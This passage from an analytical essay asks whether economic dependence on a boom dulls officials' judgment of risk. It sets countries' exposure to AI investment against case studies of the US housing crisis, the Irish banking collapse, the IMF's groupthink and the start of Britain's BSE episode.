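Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, has gained the most. The United States bought about $90 billion of computer equipment, semiconductors and other electronic components from Taiwan in the first five months of 2026, according to Mint, compared with about $20 billion in the same months of 2024. At that pace the annual total would be $216 billion, about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP of roughly $1 trillion. As with the American figures, the actual contribution to GDP is smaller, because Taiwanese exporters buy memory and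 other components from abroad. It is still many times larger than the 0.3 per cent that Furman finds for the buildout in the United States.

South Korea is exposed to AI investment largely through the price of memory. Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Demand from data centres has raised memory prices so much that, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, AI's effect on prices is large enough to raise American inflation. Sellers in such a boom ship more units and charge more for each, and both volumes and prices would drop if orders fell. If volumes dropped by 20 per cent and prices by 40 per cent, for example, revenue would fall by 52 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.6).

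Mexico is a less obvious case. Carpinelli and colleagues find that its exports of AI-related equipment now rival its traditional trade in car parts. But much of this equipment is assembled from expensive foreign chips, so Mexico keeps only a small part of the price.

### Which governments have most to lose

Taiwan and South Korea are the most exposed relative to the size of their economies, because of their exports. Any large cut in orders would hurt them, whether investors lost faith in AI or governments slowed it down for safety. Among governments with direct authority over the leading developers, California's is probably the most exposed for its size, through income tax, and it would have the least time to adjust. The American federal government has a smaller stake than one might infer from the widely quoted growth figures. It is exposed mainly to share prices, through consumer spending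 and retirement savings, so its officials have more reason to fear that speaking out would make prices fall than to fear halting construction. Norway and Japan would lose wealth more gradually, through their funds.

Economic exposure alone does not decide policy, since two of the governments at the top of this list have regulated AI. California enacted a safety law for the most advanced AI models in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter one, and South Korea's general law on AI took effect in January 2026.

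## American housing before 2008

By 2006 the United States depended on housing more heavily than it now depends on AI, and voters felt that dependence more directly. If having a stake in a boom weakens officials' judgment, it should have done so then, and officials did underestimate the danger. Researchers have since looked for the reasons in meeting transcripts, lobbying records and the house purchases of people in the mortgage business, so the evidence about motives is better than any yet available for AI.

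### How much rested on housing

Spending on building and improving homes rose from under 5 per cent of American GDP in 2000 to more than 6 per cent at its peak in the winter of 2005–06. All technology investment today amounts to around 4.5 per cent. Houses are also built on site, so home building involves few imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. Construction employed more than 7 million people, with jobs in every state.

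House prices across twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, according to the index used in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014). In Los Angeles they rose by more than 170 per cent. American homes were then worth over $20 trillion, about one and a half times GDP, and nearly seven in ten households owned one. A fall in house prices would therefore hurt people further down the income scale than a fall in AI shares would. Owners were also spending their gains. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009, found that they took out $334 billion in cash by refinancing in 2006 alone, about 2.4 per cent of GDP.

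Banks had the most dangerous exposure. Loans on property made up about a third of American commercial banks' assets, not counting the mortgage-backed bonds they also held. A loss that would only make a pension fund poorer can make a bank fail. For example, a bank might have $5 of capital for every $100 of assets, with $40 of those assets in mortgages and mortgage bonds. If these lost an eighth of their value, the bank would lose $5, which is all of its capital.

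### A warning at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for a symposium called "The Greenspan Era". Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve since 1987, was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan 2005). He argued that it might have, which was unwelcome to his audience, and said he was giving his personal views.

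Rajan accepted that new forms of finance had spread risk more widely and had, on balance, made the world much better off. But they had also produced investment firms whose size and appetite for risk could grow during a boom, and which could leave themselves exposed to small chances of very large losses. He thought that the managers' incentives were part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund manager takes a risk that earns an extra 1 per cent in an ordinary year and loses 60 per cent in a disaster, and that the yearly chance of disaster is 2 per cent. The expected return is

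0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60 = −0.22 per cent,

so investors lose by it on average. The manager, however, has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and in that time will collect bonuses and outperform more careful rivals.

Rajan concluded that economies might in some conditions be more exposed to financial-sector turmoil than before, and he proposed market-friendly policies to weaken the incentive to take excessive risk. He did not forecast a collapse in house prices. Readers who agreed with him had reason to examine banks and funds more closely, but he gave them no date or trigger to prepare for.

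Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, gave the official reply. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a deeply held belief in the benefits of private interest and technological change in a stable economy. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper slightly Luddite. The economist Alan Blinder was one of the few who spoke up for Rajan.

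A conference in Greenspan's honour was a poor place to question his legacy, and some of the hostility may have come from loyalty to him. But Kohn was describing an approach he had watched for eighteen years. The belief was already in place in the late 1980s, so it cannot have come from the housing boom, although years of growth and rising prices may have made it harder to give up.

### How Washington overrode the states

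Several states had tried to stop predatory lending, meaning loans on abusive terms or loans that the borrower was unlikely to be able to repay. North Carolina passed the first broad law in 1999, even though two of the country's largest banks were based there. Georgia passed a stricter one in 2002, which could make investors who bought an illegal loan liable for it. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's said it would no longer rate bonds containing such loans from Georgia. Without ratings, the loans were hard to sell to investors, and some lenders stopped lending in the state. The legislature weakened the law within weeks.

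In January 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, issued a rule that pre-empted (overrode) most state lending laws for those banks and their subsidiaries. The agency argued that a bank operating across the country could not work under dozens of different sets of state rules. The rule also barred national banks from lending against a house without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. State attorneys general objected that the agency was removing protections that it had neither the staff nor the inclination to replace.

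The agency had its own motive for the rule, apart from the health of the economy. Like the Office of Thrift Supervision, it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can choose between a state and a national charter. In 2002 its head, John Hawke, called pre-emption "a significant benefit of the national charter". JPMorgan Chase and the American arm of HSBC both switched to national charters in 2004. An agency competing for fee-paying banks would have wanted this rule even if housing had been a minor industry. The rule also played a limited part in the collapse, because many of the worst loans came from independent mortgage companies, such as New Century and Ameriquest, which it did not cover.

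### "Likely to be contained"

Ben Bernanke succeeded Greenspan in February 2006, as the housing market was turning. On 28 March 2007 he told a congressional committee that the effect of trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". That phrase became notorious, but his full testimony, *The economic outlook* (Bernanke 2007), was less reassuring. He also said that a jump in early defaults cast serious doubt on lenders' standards, and that the housing correction could turn out worse than the Fed expected, perhaps because of subprime loans.

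His forecast was reasonable if one looked only at the size of the loans. Bernanke noted that subprime loans with variable interest rates, where the trouble was concentrated, made up a little less than 10 per cent of all mortgages. Americans owed about $10 trillion on their homes, so these loans came to just under $1 trillion. If three in ten borrowers defaulted and lenders lost half of each loan, the total loss would be

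$1 trillion × 0.3 × 0.5 = $150 billion,

or about 1 per cent of GDP. A fall of 1 per cent in American share prices would have cost investors about as much, and markets often fall by that much in a day.

The calculation leaves out who would bear the loss. Much of it fell on banks and investment firms that had borrowed heavily against mortgage bonds. Their lenders could not tell which firms were insolvent, so they stopped lending to almost all of them. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy five days after the testimony. When Bernanke returned to the Joint Economic Committee that November, its chairman, Senator Charles Schumer, told him that subprime had proved to be a contagion.

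The testimony is weak evidence that Bernanke was protecting the boom. He was mostly worried about inflation that day, and he reported that the Fed had held its main interest rate at 5.25 per cent since the previous June, after seventeen increases in two years. An institution determined to keep house prices rising would have been reluctant to make mortgages more expensive for so long. But interest rates were the Fed's usual tool and nobody questioned its right to use them, whereas restricting what lenders could sell would have met opposition.

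### What the Fed discussed behind closed doors

The Fed's governors and the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks discuss interest rates at meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The Fed publishes full transcripts of these meetings after five years, so readers can compare what its leaders said in public with what they said to each other.

The committee did discuss a housing bubble. In June 2005 it held a special session on house prices, at which staff economists disagreed about whether homes were overpriced. One line of reasoning was that the economy had survived the collapse of technology shares after 2000 with only a mild recession, and that a fall in house prices would destroy less wealth. This seemed comforting because, at 2 cents of lost spending per dollar of lost wealth, a 30 per cent fall in homes worth $20 trillion cuts spending by

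$20 trillion × 0.3 × 0.02 = $120 billion,

which is under 1 per cent of GDP. Prices did eventually fall by over 30 per cent, but American output shrank by about 4 per cent, because the damage came mainly through the banks. In 2006 one governor, Susan Bies, told her colleagues that many securitised mortgages carried more risk than investors had noticed. Some of the necessary facts were therefore in the room.

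In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz attribute the committee's failure to put these facts together to its members' reliance on macroeconomics, which studies totals such as output, employment and inflation. The models of the time included housing as a category of spending and of household wealth, but they hardly included banks at all. Even if a member followed the housing market closely, the models had no place for the chain from a foreclosure in California to a mortgage bond, and then to an investment bank that had borrowed against the bond.

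An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tests this on the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008 using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. If members had linked foreclosures, subprime loans and mortgage securities, words about all three should have appeared in the same discussions. Instead they remained separate topics, and the language of macroeconomics dominated throughout. The committee showed surprisingly little awareness that a meltdown was under way even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and it left interest rates unchanged the next day.

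Golub, Kaya and Reay, in *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*, used the same transcripts but put more weight on habit. In their account, Fed officials knew about the relevant changes in finance but rarely discussed them, partly because the routine of the meetings left little time. Officials also trusted their ability to clean up after a crisis, which made spotting one in advance seem less urgent. On VoxEU, they point out that the Fed had supervisory authority over the companies that own banks and that several prominent people, including Rajan, had warned of trouble, so the Fed can't easily blame a lack of legal power or information.

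Deliberate silence is an unlikely explanation, because the transcripts show that the committee was as calm in private as its chairman was before Congress. But members had known since 1993 that their words would eventually become public, so they may have voiced their worst fears only outside the meetings.

Motivated belief is harder to rule out. Fligstein and colleagues found that the committee generally interpreted uncomfortable facts favourably and treated anomalies as normal or marginal. But a shared model with a piece missing would produce the same one-sided errors, because honest mistakes scatter only when people make them independently. If nineteen people use a framework that leaves out bank failures, all nineteen will underestimate the danger from banks, whatever they hope for.

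Many economists were alarmed before 2008 about America's heavy borrowing abroad. According to an essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a group of influential macroeconomists predicted that this borrowing would lead to a crisis and a collapse of the dollar, and their warnings drew attention away from the banks. Bernanke's testimony in March 2007 mentioned that the gap in the country's external accounts was 6.5 per cent of GDP. Economists who were merely comfortable with the boom would not have spent years predicting its end, so the episode supports the view that they overlooked the danger in the banks by honest mistake. Yet according to the INET essay, financial theory and the financial industry have also grown together since the 1970s, and both have benefited. If so, the industry's success helped to shape the models that officials relied on, and those models could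 influence an official who had no stake in house prices.

### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Bénabou cites Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study of mortgage managers' homes. A manager who secretly expected a crash might keep selling mortgage bonds for the bonus, but would have no reason to buy himself an overpriced house.

The researchers chose 400 middle-ranking managers from the registration list for the mortgage-bond industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas at the start of 2006, with extra weight on firms that later became prominent in the crisis. Most were vice-presidents or managing directors who traded or priced mortgage bonds. The researchers compared these managers with 400 analysts at similar firms who followed the shares of large companies outside housebuilding, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law, matched to the managers by age and place of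 work. They used public records to find nearly every home that these 1,200 people bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes in 2004–06 or at least avoided buying more. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' figures for transactions per 100 homeowners.

| Transaction and year | Mortgage managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
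| Bought an extra or dearer home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an extra or dearer home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought an extra or dearer home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than either comparison group in all three years and sold less than the analysts. In 2005, after adjustment for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 people than the analysts, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The other gaps in purchases for 2004–06 are less certain. The evidence that the managers were no more cautious than outsiders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were unusually bold. The managers bought at the highest rate in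 Southern California, which had a bigger bubble than New York but was home to few people in the sample. Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts', after adjustment for age.

Large bonuses could also explain the managers' purchases, because people who suddenly earn more buy bigger houses. But managers who expected the bonuses to stop would have bought houses that were cheap relative to their income, and these managers did not. They also sold many of their recent purchases in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs, which suggests that they had expected the good years to last. The data do not show whether any of them had bet against housing in other ways. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, and a trader could know that a particular bundle of loans was bad and still believe that house prices in general would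 hold up. E-mails that came out in later lawsuits suggest that some traders did know that particular bundles were bad.

The study thus suggests sincere error about the housing market more than concealment of a coming crash. The Inquiry Commission wrote that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions", but most of these managers apparently did not see a warning about their own homes. If people who priced mortgage bonds for a living were sincerely wrong, it is easier to believe that their regulators were too, though the study has no data on regulators.

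A sincere belief can still be shaped by self-interest. Managers who worked for sellers of mortgage bonds did worse with their own homes than those who worked for buyers, by about 6 percentage points, and managers at firms that fared badly in the crisis did worse than those at firms that fared well. One would expect this if people came to believe in the product they were paid to sell, or if optimists had sought out those jobs. Cheng and colleagues leave open a third possibility, that nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, however rationally they examined it.

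### Lobbyists and regulators

The mortgage industry fought stricter lending rules. The lenders Ameriquest and Countrywide spent millions of dollars between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory lending, according to *Q&A Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal investigation.

Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, tested whether lobbying and risky lending went together by matching lenders' lobbying on mortgage issues with their loans from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied harder made bigger loans relative to the borrower's income and increased their lending faster. The share of their loans that they sold to investors also grew faster. In areas where these lenders had expanded most quickly, more borrowers were behind on their payments in 2008. The lobbying lenders' stock did unusually badly when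 Lehman collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

Igan and colleagues found that the riskiest lenders were also the most politically active, but they measured the conduct of lenders, not regulators, so their study doesn't show that lobbying changed what officials did. The study started from newspaper reports that lobbying had stopped timely regulation, and its results fit those reports. But a lender that planned to take risks would have lobbied harder whether or not officials listened. The effect of lobbying is also hard to separate from that of economic dependence, because the lobbyists' best argument was that strict rules would cut off credit to home buyers.

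The Inquiry Commission examined the regulators and concluded in its 2011 report that the crisis was avoidable. It criticized the Federal Reserve most strongly, which had had the power since 1994 to write rules for all mortgage lenders. The Fed expected its 2001 rules to cover as many as 38 per cent of subprime loans, but lenders adjusted their terms to stay just outside the rules, which covered only about 1 per cent. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had suggested to Greenspan that the Fed send examiners into the lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not press it. The Fed did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, by which time hardly anyone was making subprime loans.

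The Commission blamed this inaction partly on faith in self-correcting markets and partly on the financial sector's money, noting that the sector had reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Only the six Democratic appointees signed the report. Three of the four Republican appointees objected that several European countries also had housing bubbles, under different regulators and lobbying laws. This is a fair objection to an explanation that relies only on Greenspan and American campaign money. It does not count against an explanation based on economic dependence, since Spain and Britain also relied on rising house prices. However, cheap credit around the world could have inflated all these markets even if officials' motives played no part.

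### How much dependence explains

Most of the important official choices came too early for dependence to have caused them. Greenspan's trust in markets went back to the 1980s, and he turned down Gramlich's idea before most of the rise in house prices. The agency that issued the 2004 rule on state laws gained fees from it. Dependence could have had more influence in 2005 and 2006, when the evidence was stronger and a reversal would have cost more. It could have given officials a reason to be content with reassuring models. The transcripts are consistent with that, but they would probably look much the same if the models alone had misled the committee.

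Georgia is the clearest example of economic dependence changing what officials did. Its lawmakers had judged the loans harmful and passed a law against them, but backed down when investors threatened to stop buying the loans. They may still have believed the loans were harmful.

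## Ireland and the IMF before 2008

In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed €365 billion of its banks' debts and deposits, nearly two and a half times the country's annual national income. Irish officials had described those banks as healthy for the previous four years, while the state grew more dependent on taxes from a property boom. The IMF, which reviews its member countries' economies, was almost as calm, though it collected no taxes from Irish property. If a financial stake were the main reason officials underestimate danger, the IMF should have judged the risks in Ireland much better than Dublin did.

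### A state that lived off a boom

Ireland's growth came mainly from exports until about 2000 and depended heavily on property after that. Construction employed about 7 per cent of workers in the early and mid-1990s and over 13 per cent by 2007. Average house prices tripled in real terms between 1994 and 2006, the steepest rise in any advanced economy in recent times, according to *The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010). Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank after the crash, led the inquiry behind the report at the finance minister's request.

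A second official inquiry, by the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, put construction output at 20 per cent of GDP by the end of 2005 (*Misjudging Risk*, 2011). That figure probably includes materials from other industries, since only 12 per cent of the workforce was in construction. But Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, put house building alone at 15 per cent of GDP in 2007, about three times the usual level. American home building peaked at little more than 6 per cent.

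The boom also changed where the state got its money. Revenue from corporation tax, capital gains tax and stamp duty (which people pay when they buy property or shares) rises and falls sharply with the economy. These taxes supplied about 8 per cent of tax revenue in 1987 and 30 per cent in 2006. Some of this came from outside property, because foreign manufacturers also paid corporation tax, the largest of the three, on their profits. But the 30 per cent excludes sales tax on new homes and the income tax that builders paid.

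Suppose, with invented numbers, that receipts from these three taxes halve in a slump and all other receipts fall by 5 per cent. The state would lose 8.6 per cent of its revenue with the 1987 mix of taxes (0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 5) and 18.5 per cent with the 2006 mix (0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 5).

Ministers treated the money as permanent. They cut income tax, raised public pay and doubled public spending in real terms between 1995 and 2007. They also gave tax relief for building hotels, holiday cottages, student housing and multi-storey car parks, and repeatedly extended these schemes past their planned end dates. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of the Irish parliament's banking inquiry, criticises the government for making long-term commitments based on such revenue. By 2006, slowing the boom would have meant breaking promises about taxes and pay as well as upsetting homeowners.

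### What the central bank published and what its economists found

From 2003 the central bank was part of the same organisation as a Financial Regulator, which supervised individual banks and had its own board. From 2004 the two published a yearly financial stability report. The table compares those reports' conclusions with the central bank's own estimates, collected by Honohan and colleagues, of how far house prices had risen above a sustainable level. The main estimation method compared house prices with rents, much as investors compare share prices with profits.

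| Report | Conclusion about the banks | Estimated overvaluation of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Their good health was unlikely to be compromised | 55–63% from rents; none from a second model |
| 2005 | "Reasonably well placed" to withstand pressures | 64–70% from rents; none from the second model |
| 2006 | "Well placed", though risks had increased | 67–73% from rents; 15% from a third model |
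| 2007 | Still "well placed", though risks had increased again | None published; the third model later gave 33% |

The second model gave a reassuring result because of a flaw in its design. It treated average mortgage size as a basic cause of house prices, alongside factors such as income. If banks lent more and buyers used the money to outbid each other, the model counted the higher prices as justified, so it could not detect a bubble inflated by bank credit.

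The 2004 report warned that house prices had never risen so much anywhere without a large correction afterwards, but suggested that this pattern, which came from the 1980s and 1990s, might no longer hold. In 2006 the committee in charge kept the estimate of 15 per cent overvaluation out of the main text and left it in an accompanying research paper. The 2007 report dropped the calculations altogether and forecast a "soft landing", meaning a gentle end to the boom. Honohan and colleagues, who describe this forecast as an apparent "triumph of hope over reality", found no quantitative work behind it.

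### Scenarios that were too mild

The central bank also tested how banks would cope with a recession. In the harsher 2006 scenario, house prices fell by about 20 per cent over three years and unemployment reached nearly 10 per cent. No bank expected to make a loss under those conditions. In the real crisis, house prices fell by about half and unemployment rose above 14 per cent.

The banks calculated these results themselves, and none had a reliable model tested on Irish data. One bank tested scenarios such as the effect of the smoking ban on pubs.

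In a separate exercise, the central bank's own staff calculated what would happen if more loans went bad. If borrowers defaulted on 5 per cent of loans and banks recovered half the money, losses would equal 2.5 per cent of all loans. The banks would on average still have about the minimum capital, but four of the twelve would fall below it. If banks recovered only a quarter of the money, nine of the twelve would fall below the minimum, and those nine held 88 per cent of the banking system's assets. The central bank gave these figures to the banks in late 2006 but did not publish them.

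The most serious omission was the risk of losing foreign funding. Irish banks' net borrowing from abroad grew from 10 per cent of GDP at the end of 2003 to over 60 per cent by early 2008, mostly to finance property. The Commission of Investigation found that neither the central bank nor the finance ministry seems to have considered what would happen if that funding stopped. The tests also did not cover how much of their own money property developers had put into their projects.

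The regulator tried only gently to restrain property lending. In 2006, for mortgages covering the full price of a house, it raised the core capital that a bank needed from 2 to 2.4 per cent of the loan. On a loan of €300,000, that was an extra €1,200. Its minutes record that the change was "not designed to interfere in the operation of the market".

For speculative commercial property, the capital requirement later rose from 4 to 6 per cent. Honohan and colleagues use an example to show how inadequate this was. A property is worth €100 million. Within a year, it has a 75 per cent chance of being worth €120 million and a 25 per cent chance of being worth €50 million. A bank that lends €70 million against it will lose €20 million if the value falls, but needs to hold only €4.2 million of capital.

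### Why staff did not press their doubts

People who worked on the stability reports told Honohan's team that their superiors wanted a very cautious tone. Senior officials feared that the media would portray the central bank as gloomy about property. In the earlier years they thought the evidence was too mixed to justify upsetting the market, and they remembered that the bank had warned in the 1990s of a housing collapse that never came. By 2006 and 2007 the evidence was stronger, but they feared that a warning would set off a crash. The organisation was hierarchical, and knowing what their superiors wanted discouraged staff from offering other assessments.

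Most of these officials seem to have thought the danger uncertain, not grave, although the record comes close to showing that they kept quiet because of what a warning would do to the market. The Commission notes that a fear of frightening the market cannot explain why the central bank gave no clear confidential warnings to other authorities. The central bank did write privately to the finance minister. In 2004 it told him that builders were completing nearly twice as many homes as the country needed, and asked him to let the tax reliefs expire. But Honohan and colleagues found nothing in these letters about the banks' stability that went beyond the public reports. Bankers who attended private meetings with the central bank also denied hearing anything stronger there. Since officials were as calm in private as in public, they probably believed most of what they published.

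The central bank had been blunter before the boom reached its height. From 1997 to 2002 the governor sent warning letters to the heads of the banks. In July 1998 he wrote that if they relaxed their standards in good times, "there will be a price to pay later in terms of excessive bad loans". The letters stopped after November 2002, about a year before the banks began to drive the boom with easier mortgages. The reorganisation of 2003 is a simpler explanation for this pattern than economic dependence, because it left some doubt about whether the governor or the new regulator should write such letters. The pattern is still what one would expect if dependence makes officials quieter.

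Peter Nyberg, a Finnish official who was the Commission's only member, had access to about 200,000 documents and held about 140 interviews. Most of the people he interviewed, in banks as well as public bodies, said that until at least the end of 2007 they had seen no major problem except a shortage of ready cash. A minority said that dissent was difficult, and some thought they could have lost their jobs or reputations if they had persistently objected. Nyberg attributes much of the failure to groupthink, in which people adopt the views of those around them without real conviction. He admits that it is hard to judge how severely dissent would have been punished.

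The regulator also deferred to the banks. It had no more than two people supervising each major bank, and its senior managers sometimes withdrew their staff's demands after a bank complained to them directly. No bank paid a penalty for breaking rules on financial soundness before 2008. The law required the regulator to promote the Irish financial industry as well as to protect stability. Stability formally had priority, but losing investors seemed a more immediate risk than a banking crisis. The link between economic dependence and lenient supervision is more direct here than in the American case, because parliament had made promoting the industry one of the regulator's duties.

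### The prime minister and the pessimists

On 4 July 2007 the taoiseach (prime minister), Bertie Ahern, departed from his script at a trade union conference to attack people who talked down the economy. He said that "cribbing and moaning" was a lost opportunity and that he did not know why people who engaged in it did not commit suicide. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach apologises for 'suicide' remarks in speech* reports that he apologised. That September, soon after savers began queuing to withdraw money from the British bank Northern Rock, he told a party meeting that people who exaggerated the slowdown knew "nothing about nothing", according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern: Economic pessimists 'know nothing about nothing'*.

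According to The Irish Times column *Carefree Bertie shows Behan-like attitude to begrudgers*, Ahern was impatient because he thought the same people had been predicting a downturn almost every year for a decade. Anyone who had acted on their first warning would have missed years of growth. But a longer boom also leaves prices further to fall, so the critics' early mistakes did not make them less likely to be right in 2007.

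The speeches came too late to have inflated the bubble, because house prices had peaked at the end of 2006. They are better evidence of the reception a central bank could expect if it gave gloomy warnings. Honohan and colleagues looked for more direct interference and found no evidence that politicians had shielded particular bankers from supervision.

### An institution with no taxes to lose

IMF staff spent two weeks in Dublin in March 2006 examining Ireland's banks and their supervisors. They concluded that the outlook was positive and that the major banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. They described their recommendations as enhancements, since they saw no fundamental weaknesses to correct. Honohan and colleagues think these findings would have removed any doubts within the central bank.

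IMF staff did mention the danger to house prices in 2007, noting that sharp rises in other countries had led to sharp falls about 40 per cent of the time. On those odds, a soft landing is more likely and an economist can honestly forecast one, but a bank supervisor still has to prepare for a sharp fall.

The IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examined these failures in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). It used internal documents and interviews to review how the IMF had monitored its members from 2004 to 2007, and found few clear warnings. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011), which reproduces a press report on the study, quotes the office's finding of "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have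 major financial crises. As late as the summer of 2008, the IMF's management was confident that the United States had avoided a hard landing. Like the Federal Reserve, the IMF relied on economic models that paid little attention to banks.

Staff also told the evaluators that they censored themselves. Some feared that strong dissent would harm their careers. Many thought they could criticise the largest member states only so far, and expected management to side with the government in any dispute. The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the IMF, enough to block major decisions. Staff also deferred to the expertise of the large and prestigious central banks in the richest countries and hesitated to challenge them. They were readier to find fault with poorer countries.

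VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* reports that the IMF's views on the United States matched the Federal Reserve's even when strains in housing and finance were evident. The IMF had examined Ireland's financial system in detail in 2000 and 2006, but it did not examine the American system the same way until after the crisis. Rajan's warning at Jackson Hole had little influence on this work, although he was the IMF's chief economist.

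In their official reply, IMF staff (2011) said the challenge was to ensure new research led to frank discussion of weaknesses, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". They evidently expected some warnings to remain confidential. A later evaluation suggests that pressure to conform went beyond warnings about crises. According to Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011), academics and national officials thought the IMF's research reached "predetermined conclusions".

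### How far the comparison goes

The IMF's mistakes show that officials can be too optimistic without depending on a boom for revenue. The IMF earns much of its income by lending to countries in trouble, and in 2008 it was cutting staff because so few were borrowing. If anything, its finances gave it a reason to be pessimistic. A fiscal stake alone therefore cannot fully explain official optimism, and the same caution applies to the IMF's statements on AI.

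But the IMF was not fully independent of governments that did have a stake in the boom. It relied heavily on Irish officials for its picture of Irish banks, so it could repeat their optimism and give it international approval. IMF staff could also own homes and hold savings whose value depended on the boom. The comparison shows that officials can be calm about a risk without depending directly on the boom, but it does not show that Irish officials would have been just as calm without that dependence.

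By 2003 or 2004 most economists outside government who studied Irish house prices thought that they were too high and would fall. Official bodies had the same evidence and more, so a lack of information about house prices cannot explain their calm. The outside economists did less well on the banks. They tended to assume that the banks had protected themselves against losses, and the regulator, the only body that could have checked, did not do so.

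Economic dependence probably strengthened existing pressures in Ireland. A junior economist in any country may hesitate to contradict a governor, but the governor has more to fear from a gloomy headline when ministers have already spent the proceeds of the boom and a large share of voters work in construction. The inquiries record both the hesitation and the fear, but they cannot measure how much weaker either would have been in a less exposed economy.

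### What hindsight does to the evidence

Inquiries begin after a disaster, when everyone knows which warnings were right. If ten countries had soaring house prices and equally calm central banks, about four would suffer a sharp fall in prices, on the IMF's estimate. Inquiries in those four would find complacent reports and ignored warnings. The other six would have them too, but nobody would look for them. Complacent reports in a country that crashed are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

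Hindsight also affects testimony. *Bertie Ahern former Taoiseach*, the Oireachtas record of his evidence to the parliamentary inquiry in 2015, shows a member asking Ahern what he had meant in 2006 by saying the boom was getting "boomier". He replied that it had unfortunately gone above "equilibrium", a judgment that was much easier to make after the crash. Witnesses may also exaggerate the pressure they were under, since it excuses their silence, or insist that nobody could have known. Honohan himself had publicly called the growth of credit "a waving red flag" in 2004, and he was investigating an institution he now led.

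Both inquiries acknowledge part of this problem. Honohan and colleagues concede that some of the remedies they discuss, such as a limit on banks' lending relative to their deposits, seem to rely on hindsight. Nyberg says it is difficult to specify when the authorities should have recognised the danger, but he settles on the end of 2005, using only figures available at the time. He also found that there were often no detailed records of what individual officials did, so he relied more on their memories. The committee's decision in 2006 to keep the 15 per cent estimate out of its main text is better evidence than anything its members said four years later, because they made it before they knew how the boom would end.

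## British beef and BSE, 1986 to 1996

In the American and Irish cases, officials with a financial stake underestimated a financial danger. The claim about AI is that a financial stake leads officials to underestimate a physical danger. That claim needs separate evidence, because officials can want to protect an industry's sales without misjudging what its products do to people. Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, is a test case. For years British ministers told the public that beef was safe, and in March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught the disease.

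### One ministry for farmers and consumers

In the mid-1990s British farmers sold £2 billion to £3 billion worth of cattle a year, and the country exported roughly £500 million worth of beef. Cattle sales were less than 0.5 per cent of GDP, whereas house building in Ireland reached 15 per cent. A collapse in beef sales would have ruined many farmers but hardly affected the national economy.

The stake was much larger for the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), which supported farmers and food companies but also controlled animal disease and shared responsibility for food safety with the Department of Health. If its officials restricted beef sales to protect consumers, they hurt the farmers they were supposed to help. Irish law later put the Financial Regulator in a similar position with banks.

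Government vets identified BSE in late 1986. For the first half of 1987, their superiors at MAFF restricted what they could tell people outside the service, largely because they worried about exports and the political reaction. This slowed the collection of data on how far the disease had spread. The restrictions are the clearest example in the episode of a financial stake changing official conduct, but they lasted only a few months.

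### A remote risk, with a warning attached

By the end of 1987 a MAFF epidemiologist had traced the disease to meat-and-bone meal, a protein feed made from the remains of animals, including cattle. One infected carcass could therefore infect many animals. In 1988 the government banned such protein in feed for cattle and sheep and ordered the slaughter of cattle with symptoms. It also asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to assess the danger to people.

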